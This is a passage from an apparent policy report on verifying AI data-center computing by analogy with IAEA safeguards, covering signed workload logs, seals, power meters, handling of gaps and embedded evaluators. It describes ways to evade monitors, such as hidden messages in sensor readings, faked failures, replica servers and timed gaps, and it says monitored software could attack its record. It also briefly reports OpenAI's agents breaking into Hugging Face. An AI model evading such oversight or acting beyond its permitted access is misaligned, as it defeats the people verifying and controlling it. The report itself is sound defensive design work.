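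Features that require new chips take the longest to deploy. For chips that count their own operations, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough data centers have them. If a manufacturer had started in late 2026, the feature would become widespread between about 2032 and 2034. Ansari notes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature.

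He also argues for a standard that the IAEA would recognise, which is that an attack on the hardware should leave evidence. He settles for this because hardware in a hostile State's hands can't be completely tamper-proof. A State laboratory could probe or edit a single chip, but doing this to thousands would be implausibly expensive. He considers the more serious threat to be a hidden function added to the design, which every chip would then contain.

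### Suitable cameras aren't on the market

An inspectorate can't simply order the IAEA's cameras, even though cameras look like the easiest feature to copy. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) looked for ways the United States could check on exported chips within about a year. Ideally, data centers would use IAEA-grade cameras, but they report that these "are not commercially available".

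They suggest substituting the Axis Q6078-E, an off-the-shelf security camera with a protected module for cryptographic keys and a digital certificate that identifies the camera. They found no confirmation that the camera adds the time or its location to its footage, so an operator might be able to replay old video.

This finding seems to conflict with Grossi's 2021 statement that the cameras at Karaj were commercially available. He may have meant that a private company makes them, or that they contain standard parts. Either could be true even if no supplier will sell a hundred of them to a data center.

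An inspectorate could probably put an ordinary video camera and a separate signing module in one sealed housing, as the IAEA did with the DCM-14. But somebody would have to design that housing, try to defeat it and approve it, which takes the IAEA years.

Avellar and Grunewald copy some IAEA methods that need no special camera. Each camera should be in view of another, and laser scanners could create a virtual boundary around the equipment. They worry particularly about AI-generated video replacing a live feed. Signing the video inside the camera would expose a replaced feed, but it would not reveal a screen placed in front of the lens. The second camera and the laser scanners help detect such a screen.

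### Seven features and their counterparts

A data-center log could copy at least seven features from IAEA equipment. Most of the components exist, but nobody appears to have combined them for an outside inspectorate.

| IAEA feature | Data-center counterpart | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signing at the source | Chip signs its identity, its software and a record of its work | Attestation exists, workload records are prototypes |
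| Key erasure on tampering | Enclosure around a chip or server that wipes its keys | Proposed |
| Counters and time stamps | Numbered, chained records that both sides time on arrival | Components exist, arrangement proposed |
| State-of-health reports | Signed reports of temperature, errors and power | Data exist, signing for an inspectorate proposed |
| Local storage through outages | Operator keeps the full data, inspectorate keeps hashes | Ordinary technology, arrangement proposed |
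| Paired independent devices | Chip's record and a separate power or current sensor | Laboratory prototype |
| Carriage over the operator's network | Records cross the operator's links, and he can check what leaves | Detailed design, not built |

### Signing and key erasure

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has keys fused into it at manufacture, checks its firmware's signature at startup, and can issue an attestation report. According to Ansari, Nvidia built these features for cloud computing, where several customers share machines, and they don't protect the chip's operation from physical attack. In the work he reviewed, the features also didn't yet cover jobs spread over many chips, which is how companies train large models, though Nvidia had indicated that a later generation would.

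Tools for recording the computing work itself are less developed. Baker and colleagues mention an open-source version of signed workload certificates but call it limited. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined certificates that would link each output to an input, a model and a hardware configuration, and found academic designs but no production-stage implementation.

*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working proof of concept that signs a record of a training job. A verifier can check the signature and the hashes of the files involved. But the platform manages the single key pair used for every signature, so a valid signature shows what the platform recorded, not what a chip did. An operator who runs the platform can sign a false record. The signing happens too far from the source of the data, a problem Tolk and colleagues would probably recognise.

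Moving the signing into the AI chip means trusting the chip's maker. Baker and colleagues report that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. By Intel's count, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's protected-computing features and roots of trust in 2024. Some hardware flaws cannot be patched, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

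An inspectorate could instead add its own devices beside existing chips. Baker and colleagues suggest network taps that copy a random sample of the data passing between servers, for comparison with what the operator declared. EDAS, a Sandia system, similarly copies and signs the signal from an operator's sensor. However, tapping all the traffic between chips would require manufacturers to redesign some networking hardware.

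The closest counterpart to a seal that erases its keys is the FlexHEG, or flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. A security processor shares an enclosure with the AI chip and monitors the data going in and out. If the enclosure detects an intrusion, it wipes the secrets and can permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses. Ansari reports that FlexHEG's designers are confident that some version is feasible but think a high standard of physical security could take several years to achieve.

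For a log, the enclosure would need only to erase the keys, not blow the chip's fuses. Suppose the enclosures on 1,000 accelerators (AI chips) give one false alarm a year. If the enclosure erases only the keys, somebody has to visit, check the chip and issue new keys. If it also blows the fuses, the operator loses a $30,000 chip because of a faulty sensor and may reasonably refuse such equipment. Blowing the fuses is useful for an agreement that aims to stop forbidden work as well as record it.

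### Counters, clocks and state-of-health reports

Numbering and chaining records requires no new technology, but the operator must not be able to reset the count. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for its operations, data traffic and power use, and some proposals would adapt them. Ansari considers this the cheapest way to measure computation but the weakest against an adversary, because software can reach the counters through the firmware and Nvidia intended them for debugging.

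*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to time-stamp records without trusting a clock inside the device. A gateway hashes all the data entering and leaving a data center. The inspectorate receives only the hashes, and both sides record when each one arrives. If the operator later claims that a record dates from Tuesday, the inspectorate can check whether it had the hash by Tuesday. During an outage, the device's own clock is the only source for the time.

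State-of-health data are easier to obtain because cloud companies already record chip-hours, power draw and network use for billing and maintenance. Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as deployable now. An inspectorate would also need the device to sign the reports.

A data-center log would also need to limit what its reports contain. Cankaya and colleagues warn that readings such as a chip's temperature or fan speed could carry hidden messages, since no outsider can check the exact values. If an operator could freely choose one byte in each report, and 1,000 accelerators each reported once a minute, the operator could send out 1.44 megabytes a day. A one-terabyte model would take about 1,900 years to send at that rate, but the result of a secret experiment might fit into a single day's reports. Rounding the readings would leave less room for messages and would still show when a chip is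 overheating.

### Storage, a second device and the operator's network

Under the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the operator stores the full data for as long as the agreement requires, and the inspectorate keeps the hashes. The operator's secrets stay in its building, and the inspectorate can use the hashes to detect any change to the data. But the operator could still refuse to hand over the data, as Iran did with its sealed recordings.

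A chip's signed record is effectively the operator's equipment recording its own activity, so the inspectorate needs a second, independent device. A meter on the chip's power supply is the obvious candidate. It can distinguish a busy chip from an idle one, and perhaps one kind of work from another, but it can't identify the software.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) pursues this idea by measuring the current flowing into an Nvidia H200. A related public dataset contains recordings of training, ordinary use of a finished model, and work unrelated to AI. Some of the training is hidden in periods declared as ordinary use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) also explores ways to identify work from hardware's physical signals.

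Earlier classifiers correctly identified AI training 95% of the time across ten model designs, but the operators in those tests weren't trying to deceive anyone. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested these classifiers against deliberate evasion and that no published study gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use.

The meter also has to be close enough to the chip to detect changes in its power use. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each. In a hall with 1,000 of them, one busy chip accounts for 0.1% of the total, which a small change in cooling could hide, compared with about 3% on a rack of 32. Baker and colleagues accept that one sensor per rack might be enough if the inspectorate can tolerate larger errors, since putting one on every data-center chip would mean making and installing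 millions.

Status records could travel over the operator's own network, just as authenticated IAEA data travel over a host State's. Signatures would protect the records from tampering by the operator, but the operator would also want to know that the inspectorate's devices weren't sending out his models. Baker and colleagues suggest disconnecting the devices from the internet, which would reassure him but prevent nightly checks like those the IAEA uses to detect failing instruments.

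The gateway deals with this through a passive optical splitter, which sends part of the light in a fibre down a second fibre. The operator receives a copy of everything sent to the inspectorate and can confirm that it consists only of hashes. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other controls. Cankaya and colleagues build on *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), which proposed "digital perimeters" around a cluster's traffic.

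Financial regulators and military networks already use the gateway's main building blocks. But Cankaya and colleagues have only simulated their gateway design, at about 39 megabits a second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits a second. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

### 1,000 accelerators, one record a minute

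Suppose a data center has 1,000 accelerators, and each sends the inspectorate a signed status record every minute. Each record contains a running number, the time, the software measurement, the chip's workload and temperature, any errors, and the hash of the previous record. The data center produces

1,000 × 60 × 24 = 1,440,000 records a day.

A hall that produces 1.44 million one-kilobyte records a day would generate 1.44 gigabytes of data daily. A 90-day local copy would need about 130 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive. The records are easy to store and send but hard to review. If 0.1% are missing, reviewers would have 1,440 gaps to check each day. At five minutes per gap, that would take 120 hours, or 15 people working eight-hour shifts.

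Software can do most of the work of sorting gaps in a log by cause, starting with the record numbers. Suppose record 50,000 is stamped 12:00 and the next record to arrive is stamped 12:04. If that record is number 50,004, the device made three records in between that were lost on the way. If it is number 50,001, the device made none in between, so there is nothing to retrieve.

When record numbers are missing from the sequence, the inspectorate's computer requests those records from the local store. If the copies have valid signatures and fit the hash chain, the computer can close the gap without human involvement. For any remaining gaps, it compares the chip's last state-of-health reports with readings from the separate power meter.

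| What the inspectorate sees | Likely explanation | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers missing, but local storage supplies the records | Network fault | None |
| Numbers missing, and no local copies | Failed drive, or deletion | Visit, unless the drive had reported faults |
| No records made, errors beforehand, no power | Crash or repair | Compare with the operator's maintenance declaration |
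| No records made, normal power | Logging failed or somebody disabled it | Ask the operator the same day, and visit if he can't explain it |
| Keys erased, or numbering restarted | Fault, replacement or intrusion | Visit |

Of the 1,440 records missing on an ordinary day, 1,380 might be single losses that can be filled in from the local store. The other 60 might come from two accelerators whose records stopped for half an hour each. If one had reported memory errors and its power use fell to zero, only the other, which drew full power throughout, would need a person's attention.

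Real failures will keep producing such cases. Cankaya and colleagues use public data from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model to estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours. A thousand accelerators run for 24,000 chip-hours a day, so they would fail about once every two days, or 43 times in 90 days. Chance would often move that total up or down by six or seven, so an operator could fake five extra failures without making the total unusual.

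Missing records wouldn't hide much computing. If the chips ran at full speed during every missing minute, a loss of 0.1% of the records would hide 24 chip-hours a day, or 2,160 in 90 days. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, that is about 3 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 1/3,200 of the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. Scattered gaps can't conceal a large training run, but one well-timed gap might give somebody time to open an enclosure or exchange a server. The inspectorate should therefore pay more attention to what else happened during the gaps than to how many there were.

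False records are harder to find than missing ones, because nothing looks wrong until somebody checks. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the inspectorate checks *k* at random, its chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would detect misreporting in 0.1% of records with 96% probability, however many records there are. In this example, the inspectorate would check one record in 450. The formula assumes that checking a false record always exposes it. A power meter can't guarantee that if the record misstates the type of work rather than the amount.

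### Unlisted chips and dummy servers

The log would not reveal unregistered accelerators. All 1.44 million records could arrive on time from a hall that also contained 200 of them, so an inspectorate would have to find them with cameras, entrance checks or a power meter for the whole building. The design by Cankaya and colleagues also requires physical monitoring, because its gateway is useless if data can leave by another route.

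A server that doesn't work, on the other hand, can pass a camera check. In 2026 American prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with Super Micro, a server manufacturer, for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald report that the scheme involved non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, meant to be shown to inspectors in place of equipment that had already gone to China.

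A camera would have recorded full racks throughout. A cryptographic challenge would have exposed the replicas, because only a working chip with the right key can answer it. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first, then confirming with attestation from a powered-on chip. But an answer doesn't show that the chip is in the rack, since the operator could forward the challenge to a chip in another building. The response time limits how far away that chip can be, but not precisely enough to tell one rack from the next.

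Inspectors could link a chip's identity to its location, as they do with a cask of spent fuel. An inspector would watch the chip answer the challenge, close the enclosure around it, seal it and leave a camera facing the rack. From then on, the seal and the camera would show that the chip was still there, and the log would record what the chip ran.

The arrangement has to keep working during ordinary repairs. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 accelerators in which about 0.45% needed physical replacement each year. During a genuine replacement, the seal would log an opening, the camera would show a technician at the right rack, and the old chip's records would stop and the new chip's would begin under a different key. If the camera showed the technician but the old chip's records never stopped, an inspector would need to find out which chip was sending them, and from where.

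## What would a shared-equipment agreement for a data center have to settle?

An attested workload log would depend heavily on the operator, who owns the chips that sign the records, the network that carries them and usually the building. Even if the inspectorate added its own logging device, it would need the operator's power and floor space, and the operator's technicians would walk past it every day. In IAEA terms this is joint-use equipment, and it needs a written agreement.

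Nobody seems to have published a draft of such an agreement, so the terms below are inferences, mostly from the IAEA's joint-use rules and its experience in Iran and North Korea. The numbers are illustrative. Sources of ideas from published proposals are credited by name.

Suppose a data center has 10,000 accelerators in 313 racks of up to 32. A sealed logging device on each rack collects the chips' signed records, measures the rack's power use, signs the results and sends them out. The device sends nothing to the chips, so they keep working if it fails.

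### Ownership, seals and keys

The operator doesn't want a monitoring device in its hall that might leak its models or that it can't move in a fire, and the inspectorate doesn't want the operator to open the device unobserved. The inspectorate could own the devices while both sides seal them, as the IAEA does with common seals. In an emergency, the operator could cut the seals, provided it reported doing so within an hour.

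Before installation, the operator could also pick some devices at random and take them apart. Baker and colleagues want both sides to vet any device that taps a network, and Iran received a sample IAEA camera to examine in 2021. If 10% of the devices contained a hidden transmitter and the operator dismantled ten, it would have about a 65% chance of opening at least one with a transmitter. This would use up ten devices and show the operator exactly how the rest work.

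Both sides have reason to worry about signing keys, because anyone who holds a device's private key can forge its records. Each device should therefore create its own private key and never release it. The inspectorate would certify the matching public key, and the operator would countersign the list of devices so that nobody could add one that doesn't exist. But either side could delay a new device by refusing to sign.

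None of these keys should be able to stop a chip. Baker and colleagues urge caution about verification tools that double as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

### Repairs and software updates

When a device breaks, the operator wants it working again within the hour, but the inspectorate would rather nobody touched it until an inspector arrives. Sealed spares would largely satisfy both. The inspectorate would leave certified spares in a sealed cabinet on site, and the operator's technician could replace the whole device on camera without opening the broken one or the spare.

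If 5% of the 313 devices fail each year, about four will fail in a typical quarter, and ten spares would be too few in only about one quarter in 400. This assumes failures are independent, but a faulty update could disable dozens of devices at once. The more serious problem is that every replacement gives a technician a legitimate reason to handle the cables between the chips and the logging device.

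The agreement also needs a rule for updating the logging device. An unpatched device is a security risk inside the operator's building, but a hasty patch can invalidate the inspectorate's security review. The inspectorate could sign every update and show the operator the source code a month before installation. Urgent fixes could skip the month's wait, but they would then run for a while without a full review by either side.

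The accelerators' own firmware is harder to handle, because the manufacturer writes it and the operator wants each release immediately. If a review took longer than the interval between releases, an up-to-date chip would never be running reviewed firmware. Instead of waiting for the review, the operator could install any release the manufacturer had signed and report its hash the same day. The inspectorate would treat the chip's records as provisional and rely more on the power meters until it finished the review, so its firm conclusions would always be delayed by as long as the review took.

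### Declarations and readings

The operator wants to keep its research plans secret and to change them at short notice, while the inspectorate wants the declaration fixed before the operator learns which jobs inspectors will check. A hash can meet both needs. Before each job starts, the operator describes the chips, the software and the expected chip-hours in a file, and sends the inspectorate only the file's hash. If the inspectorate later picks that job, the operator hands over the file, and the inspectorate uses the hash to check whether it is the original.

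The file also needs a long random number. Without one, the inspectorate could guess short descriptions, such as "training, 32 chips, 10 hours", and hash each guess until one matched. The operator could correct a declaration by sending a new hash, but the old one would stay on record. This arrangement mainly disadvantages the inspectorate, which can't look for patterns across files it never opens.

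Withholding the inspectorate's data from the operator is less useful in a data center than in a nuclear plant, because the operator already knows what its chips did. But the operator could still exploit errors in the power meters, so it shouldn't see their readings before it declares what the chips did. It also shouldn't know in advance which jobs the inspectorate will check.

The operator needs to check that nobody has hidden pieces of a model in the readings that leave its building. The device could encrypt each day's readings, send them in messages of fixed size, and give the operator the decryption key the next day, after the declarations are final. At two bytes a second, 313 racks would send about 54 megabytes a day. If all the devices were rigged to leak data, they could leak that much before the operator noticed. That is a tiny part of a one-terabyte model but could hold a lot of source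 code.

The operator could also compare the released readings with those from its own meters and gradually work out the errors in the inspectorate's meters, so the inspectorate would have to recalibrate or exchange them unpredictably. Tolk and Zendel note that a partner may never see some of the data from shared IAEA equipment, and the method for choosing which jobs to check should probably be withheld too.

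### Copies, withdrawal and damaged devices

The operator wants detailed records to stay in its building, and the inspectorate wants them to survive whatever happens there. If the inspectorate holds only hashes, it can tell that a record is missing but can't recover its contents.

Even that would help. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the incident inside OpenAI. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the nonprofits got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after pointing out gaps. If they had held a hash of every transcript from the start, they could have listed exactly which ones were missing.

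The two sides could keep an encrypted copy of the records in a third country and split the key among the operator, the inspectorate and a neutral custodian, so that any two could open it. The operator could then no longer block access alone, but the other two could read the records without its consent. Many operators would refuse to store models or code this way. They might accept those terms for the thin status records, which come to about 14 gigabytes a day for 10,000 accelerators.

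If cooperation stops, the operator will want its secrets back, while the inspectorate will want to finish checking past activity. The agreement could require 90 days' notice, keep the monitoring running until then, and give the inspectorate a lasting right to check everything recorded before the end date. Iran's sealed recordings show why that right should be in writing. The operator would have to accept three more months of monitoring that it no longer wants.

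A determined State could still expel inspectors within weeks, as North Korea did in 2002. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests allowing only States that comply with international safeguards to import the most advanced chips. A State that left would lose future supplies but keep the chips it already had.

The agreement would need to set deadlines for collecting and examining damaged devices, because a broken device might contain the operator's data or evidence of tampering. At Karaj, inspectors first saw the cameras 73 days after the attack. The two sides could agree to photograph the device where it lies, put every fragment in a box under both sides' seals within three days, and open the box together within two weeks. The operator couldn't clear or repair that part of the hall until somebody had collected the pieces.

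### How long a gap may last

Equipment fails, so the operator needs some tolerance for gaps in the logs, and the inspectorate needs a limit it can enforce. A limit set only in hours would treat a gap from one rack the same as a gap from a whole hall. Scher and Thiergart describe a better basis, "compute accounting", in which the data center keeps a registry of its chips' work, the verifier checks it, and the operator then shows that the remaining unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation.

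Suppose the agreement restricts training runs above 10²⁵ operations. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, such a run takes

10²⁵ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 6.9 million chip-hours.

If the agreement allows 1% of that to go unmonitored each year, the allowance is about 69,000 chip-hours. It would run out in about seven hours if the whole hall went unmonitored, but would last 90 days for a single rack. That is plenty of time to swap the rack's chips, so each device also needs its own limit of, say, 72 hours.

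The allowance has to cover all of an operator's data centers together, and probably all the data centers in a State. Otherwise 100 data centers could each use their 1% for part of the same forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart warn that distributed training could let many modest sites work together in this way.

Missing the deadline should itself be a breach. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, so the inspectorate wouldn't have to prove what the chips were doing. This rule would be hard on an honest operator whose building has flooded or been bombed. The agreement could pause the deadline while a site is dangerous but still require daily reports, and let a third party decide when inspectors can safely return. An operator could still exaggerate the danger for a while, and an honest one would have to persuade the third party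 that the danger was real.

After a long gap in monitoring, the operator wants to resume normal operation quickly, while the inspectorate wants a new baseline it can rely on. To set that baseline, inspectors would recount the chips, have each one answer a cryptographic challenge in front of them, and reseal the racks. At two minutes per chip, 10,000 chips would take 333 inspector-hours, or a little over four working days for ten inspectors. The operator could keep most racks running during this work.

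That establishes what is in the hall now, but the inspectorate also has to find out what the chips did during the gap. Scher and Thiergart suggest re-running part of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust. If the gap lasted a day, 240,000 chip-hours would be in question, and re-running a random 1% would occupy a 128-chip cluster for about 19 hours. The operator would have to save intermediate versions of its model and allow its code to run on the trusted cluster. Work that it couldn't or wouldn't submit for checking would count against the yearly allowance.

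### A device fails during a training run

Suppose the 10,000 accelerators are on day 18 of a 30-day training run when, at 23:00, one rack's logging device stops. The operator wants to replace it that night. Under the terms above, the night might go like this:

1. At 23:05 the inspectorate's computer notices that the rack's records have stopped. The other 312 devices are still reporting, and the training continues.
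2. At 23:20 the operator declares a failure and asks to use a spare. The computer confirms that both cameras covering the rack are working and that the device reported no tampering, and it approves the exchange without waking anybody.
3. By 23:50 a technician has removed the failed device on camera, put it unopened in a box with a numbered seal, and connected the spare.
4. By 00:10 the spare has challenged all 32 chips, received answers signed with the expected keys, and started logging.
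5. Within two weeks an inspector collects the box, and both sides watch as a laboratory opens the device.

The gap lasts 70 minutes and covers about 37 chip-hours, or roughly 1/1,900 of the yearly allowance. If the chips stored their own records during that time, the spare can collect them, and only the power readings are lost.

Without sealed spares, the operator would have to wait for an inspector. If the inspector took 36 hours to arrive and a chip-hour was worth $2, the choices would compare as follows:

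| What happens to the rack | Chip-hours unmonitored | Value of lost computing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technician installs a sealed spare that night | 37 | None |
| Rack keeps working until the inspector arrives | 1,152 | None |
| Rack stands idle and the run continues without it | 0 | About $2,300 |
| The whole run stops | 0 | $720,000 |

An operator in the situation described in the last row would have a strong reason to install its own replacement and argue about it later. If the run can continue without the rack, waiting would cause little disruption, so the agreement might also require the operator to keep a spare rack ready.

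The automatic approval should not apply if a camera is dark, if the device reported tampering before it failed, or if many devices fail together. Forty silent racks would use up two-thirds of the yearly allowance in 36 hours, so an inspector should set out the night they go silent.

An operator could also break a device on purpose to reach the cables. The laboratory might find out how the device failed, and a third failure on the same rack in a month would be suspicious whatever it found.

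### What outsiders could do in 2026

AI companies began to agree to outside scrutiny in 2026, though for a different purpose. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises "access comparable to an employee's" but says there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, includes a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Reuters notes that the accord doesn't specify how the reviews should work.

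OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four pilots on 16 November. The companies and evaluators have reported these terms:

| Evaluator and host | Reported access | Reported limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with selected models, including at least one internal one | OpenAI supplies the on-site devices and decides on further access |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems | OpenAI may withhold information on security or commercial grounds |
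| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions of a model, and monitoring records, from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | A narrower scope than METR proposed |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Use of its own software to analyse models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |
| Faculty, part of Accenture, at Anthropic | Employee-like access promised | Details unsettled in September |

None of these terms appears to let an evaluator install its own hardware, seal anything or hold signing keys. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, evaluators may use some of their own tools and tests, but on equipment that OpenAI provides. Goodfire comes closest to installing something, but its platform is software, and if it runs on OpenAI's computers, OpenAI could presumably alter or remove it.

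A confidential evaluation goes further than the embedded pilots in one respect, because an outsider can keep a secret from the developer while testing the developer's model. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes three Google DeepMind researchers as writing, about one such evaluation, that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This secrecy protects the test questions but doesn't create a record of what else the developer's chips are running.

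Critics mostly complain that the access is too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR saying that evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee doing similar work. Even that access would be weaker than the IAEA's, because an employee normally uses the company's equipment and can't stop the company from changing it.

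The evaluators may not need the hardware, since they are studying how models behave rather than how many chips ran and for how long. An inspectorate could still borrow the term under which Transluce will report publicly what access it asked for and what OpenAI declined, much as the IAEA reports Iran's refusals to its Board. Disputes in that pilot can go no higher than a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and a foreign government would be unlikely to accept that.

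Voluntary access also puts pressure on evaluators. Reuters reports that METR and Redwood stood by their findings on Hugging Face but said the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in had shaped how they wrote and redacted the report. An inspectorate whose rights were fixed before an incident would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

Baker and colleagues list voluntary commitments by companies as one way to start pilot programmes. OpenAI and Transluce plan a longer assessment in early 2027, and an assessment of that kind could include a sealed device on a single rack. The device would reveal little about OpenAI's work, but its first failure at night would show both sides whether their repair terms worked.

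## Where does the comparison with nuclear safeguards fail?

A sealed logging device on a rack would prove where a record came from in much the same way as an IAEA camera, but it would monitor something different. The comparison fails in three ways. Somebody can copy an AI model without leaving anything missing for an inspector to find, an accurate record of a job doesn't show what the resulting model can do or what it is for, and the monitored software may be able to attack the record. The other problems mostly make monitoring slower or more expensive, and nuclear inspectors have already dealt with versions of several of them.

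| Objection | Does it apply to nuclear safeguards? | Effect on the comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computation leaves no object to count | Partly, in plants where material flows continuously | Raises the cost of monitoring, but defeats the comparison for copied models and unrecorded work |
| The monitored chip produces the log | Yes, where inspectors use the operator's instruments | Raises the cost |
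| Logs may expose secrets | Yes, in enrichment plants | Raises the cost |
| A true record doesn't show purpose | Yes, but uranium has a measurable danger level | Defeats it for rules on purpose or capability |
| AI changes within months | Yes, in the slow response to violations | Raises the cost |
| Hardware and software change constantly | Partly | Raises the cost |
| No AI inspectorate exists | It did in the 1950s | Delays monitoring |
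| The monitored software can act | No | Defeats it for any record the software can reach |

### Following a flow instead of an object

A camera can follow a cask of spent fuel because the cask is large and needs a crane to move. But a chip can switch within seconds from answering customers' questions to training a model, and when the job ends there may be nothing in the data center to show what the job was.

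But nuclear safeguards also cover plants where the material is not in items that are easy to count. The IAEA handbook describes instruments that track the volume, density and temperature of plutonium solutions in a reprocessing plant's tanks, and software that compares the changes with the declared process. CANDU reactors, a Canadian design, can refuel while running, so detectors count the spent fuel bundles as they pass and record their direction.

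The closest nuclear counterpart to a data center may be Georges Besse II, a very large gas-centrifuge uranium enrichment plant at Pierrelatte in France. Uranium enters from cylinders as a gas and leaves as enriched product and depleted "tails". *The New Verification Approach Based on Continuous Collection and Analysis* (Vial, Ganzorig et al., 2021) describes how Euratom and the IAEA follow this flow. Every ten minutes they receive the weight of each cylinder connected to the process. They also receive data from the instruments that measure enrichment and from the scales that weigh cylinders entering and leaving. Software then checks that the uranium that went in matches the uranium that came out.

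Suppose the plant takes in 1,000 kg of natural uranium, 0.711% of which is uranium-235, and turns it into product at 4% and tails at 0.3%. If *P* is the mass of the product in kilograms, the uranium-235 balances when

1,000 × 0.00711 = 0.04*P* + 0.003(1,000 − *P*),

which gives about 111 kg of product and 889 kg of tails. If the scales instead show 117 kg of product and 933 kg of tails, the plant has produced 50 kg more than it declared as feed. Somebody has probably connected an undeclared cylinder.

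Computing time can be balanced in a similar way, because a chip has only 24 hours in a day. A hall with 1,000 chips has 24,000 chip-hours a day. If the operator declares 20,000 chip-hours of work and 4,000 of idle time, but the power meters show only 2,500 idle chip-hours, the declaration omits 1,500 chip-hours of work.

How quickly chips change jobs matters less if the meter keeps a running total. A cylinder's weight reflects everything that has flowed into it since the last reading, and an electricity meter likewise includes the energy used by a job that starts and ends between two readings. However, total energy use shows only roughly how much work the chips did. To tell one kind of work from another, the inspectorate would need much more frequent readings.

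Material balance accounting doesn't work for AI models trained on the chips. If somebody diverts 50 kg of uranium, the plant's inventory is 50 kg short, but copying a trained model leaves the original in place and changes no total. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, has no direct nuclear parallel. It adds that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive.

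After a gap in monitoring, nuclear inspectors can look for missing material, and a few particles of uranium may reveal work that ended years earlier. Samples taken from a chip would not show what it computed months ago. Data-center inspectors could re-run declared jobs from files that the operator saved, but they could not re-run a job that the operator never declared and whose files it deleted.

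### Relying on the operator's own instruments

An IAEA camera plays no part in running a nuclear plant, but in most data-center proposals the monitored chip or its server produces the log. Someone who controls the chip might therefore also control the evidence.

At Georges Besse II, the scales belong to the operator, Orano. The partners considered splitting the signals at the weighing sensors but judged it unrealistic. The inspectorates instead take the readings from Orano's control equipment, one step further from the sensors.

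The inspectorates have several reasons to trust the readings. The data go into their custody immediately, so Orano can't revise them at the end of the month, when it knows what would make the books balance. To go unnoticed, a false weight would also have to agree with the other scales, the enrichment readings and the flow through the rest of the plant. Inspectors still make unannounced visits to check which stations have cylinders attached and to take gas samples, and they weigh and measure a small number of cylinders themselves.

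Vial and colleagues report that the new approach cut the IAEA's inspection effort, in person-days, by 60%. They worked for the organisations that developed the system and wrote after only a few months of routine use. The saving depends on Euratom, which kept its own effort unchanged. Its inspectors visit more often, maintain the computers, and carry out physical checks that the IAEA then authenticates.

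A data center could combine evidence in a similar way, using the network taps and power sensors that Baker and colleagues describe in their RAND paper. They warn that until researchers make substantial progress, a State could probably get around both these devices and the chips' own security features.

The checks on a chip would also have to be in place before the work began. An inspector who doubts Orano's scales can weigh a full cylinder on another scale next week, but she can't go back and measure the power a chip used last week. Re-running the declared job would show only whether it produces the declared result. Independent evidence is possible in a data center, but it would cost more because the inspectorate would have to install its meters before it had any reason for suspicion.

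### Secrets and yes-or-no monitors

A detailed log could expose a model's weights, its source code or customers' data, whereas a picture of a storage pond reveals little of commercial value. Enrichment plants are a fairer comparison because their owners guard centrifuge designs as trade secrets, and another State could use those designs to make material for weapons. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, who later led Pakistan's enrichment programme, copied centrifuge designs while working for a Dutch subcontractor.

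The enrichment company Urenco supported a monitor that would reveal very little. Baker, Dekker and colleagues (1994), in *Developments in Safeguards as Applicable to Urenco's Enrichment Plants*, describe trials of the Continuous Enrichment Monitor (CEMO) in Britain and the Netherlands. CEMO reports whether it can confirm that the plant is producing only low-enriched uranium. It works in four steps:

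1. A detector on the product pipe counts the gamma rays that uranium-235 emits at about 186 kiloelectronvolts. The count, *y*, shows how much uranium-235 is in the pipe.
2. A small radioactive source sends X-rays through the pipe. The gas absorbs some of them, and the amount absorbed gives the gas pressure, *p*.
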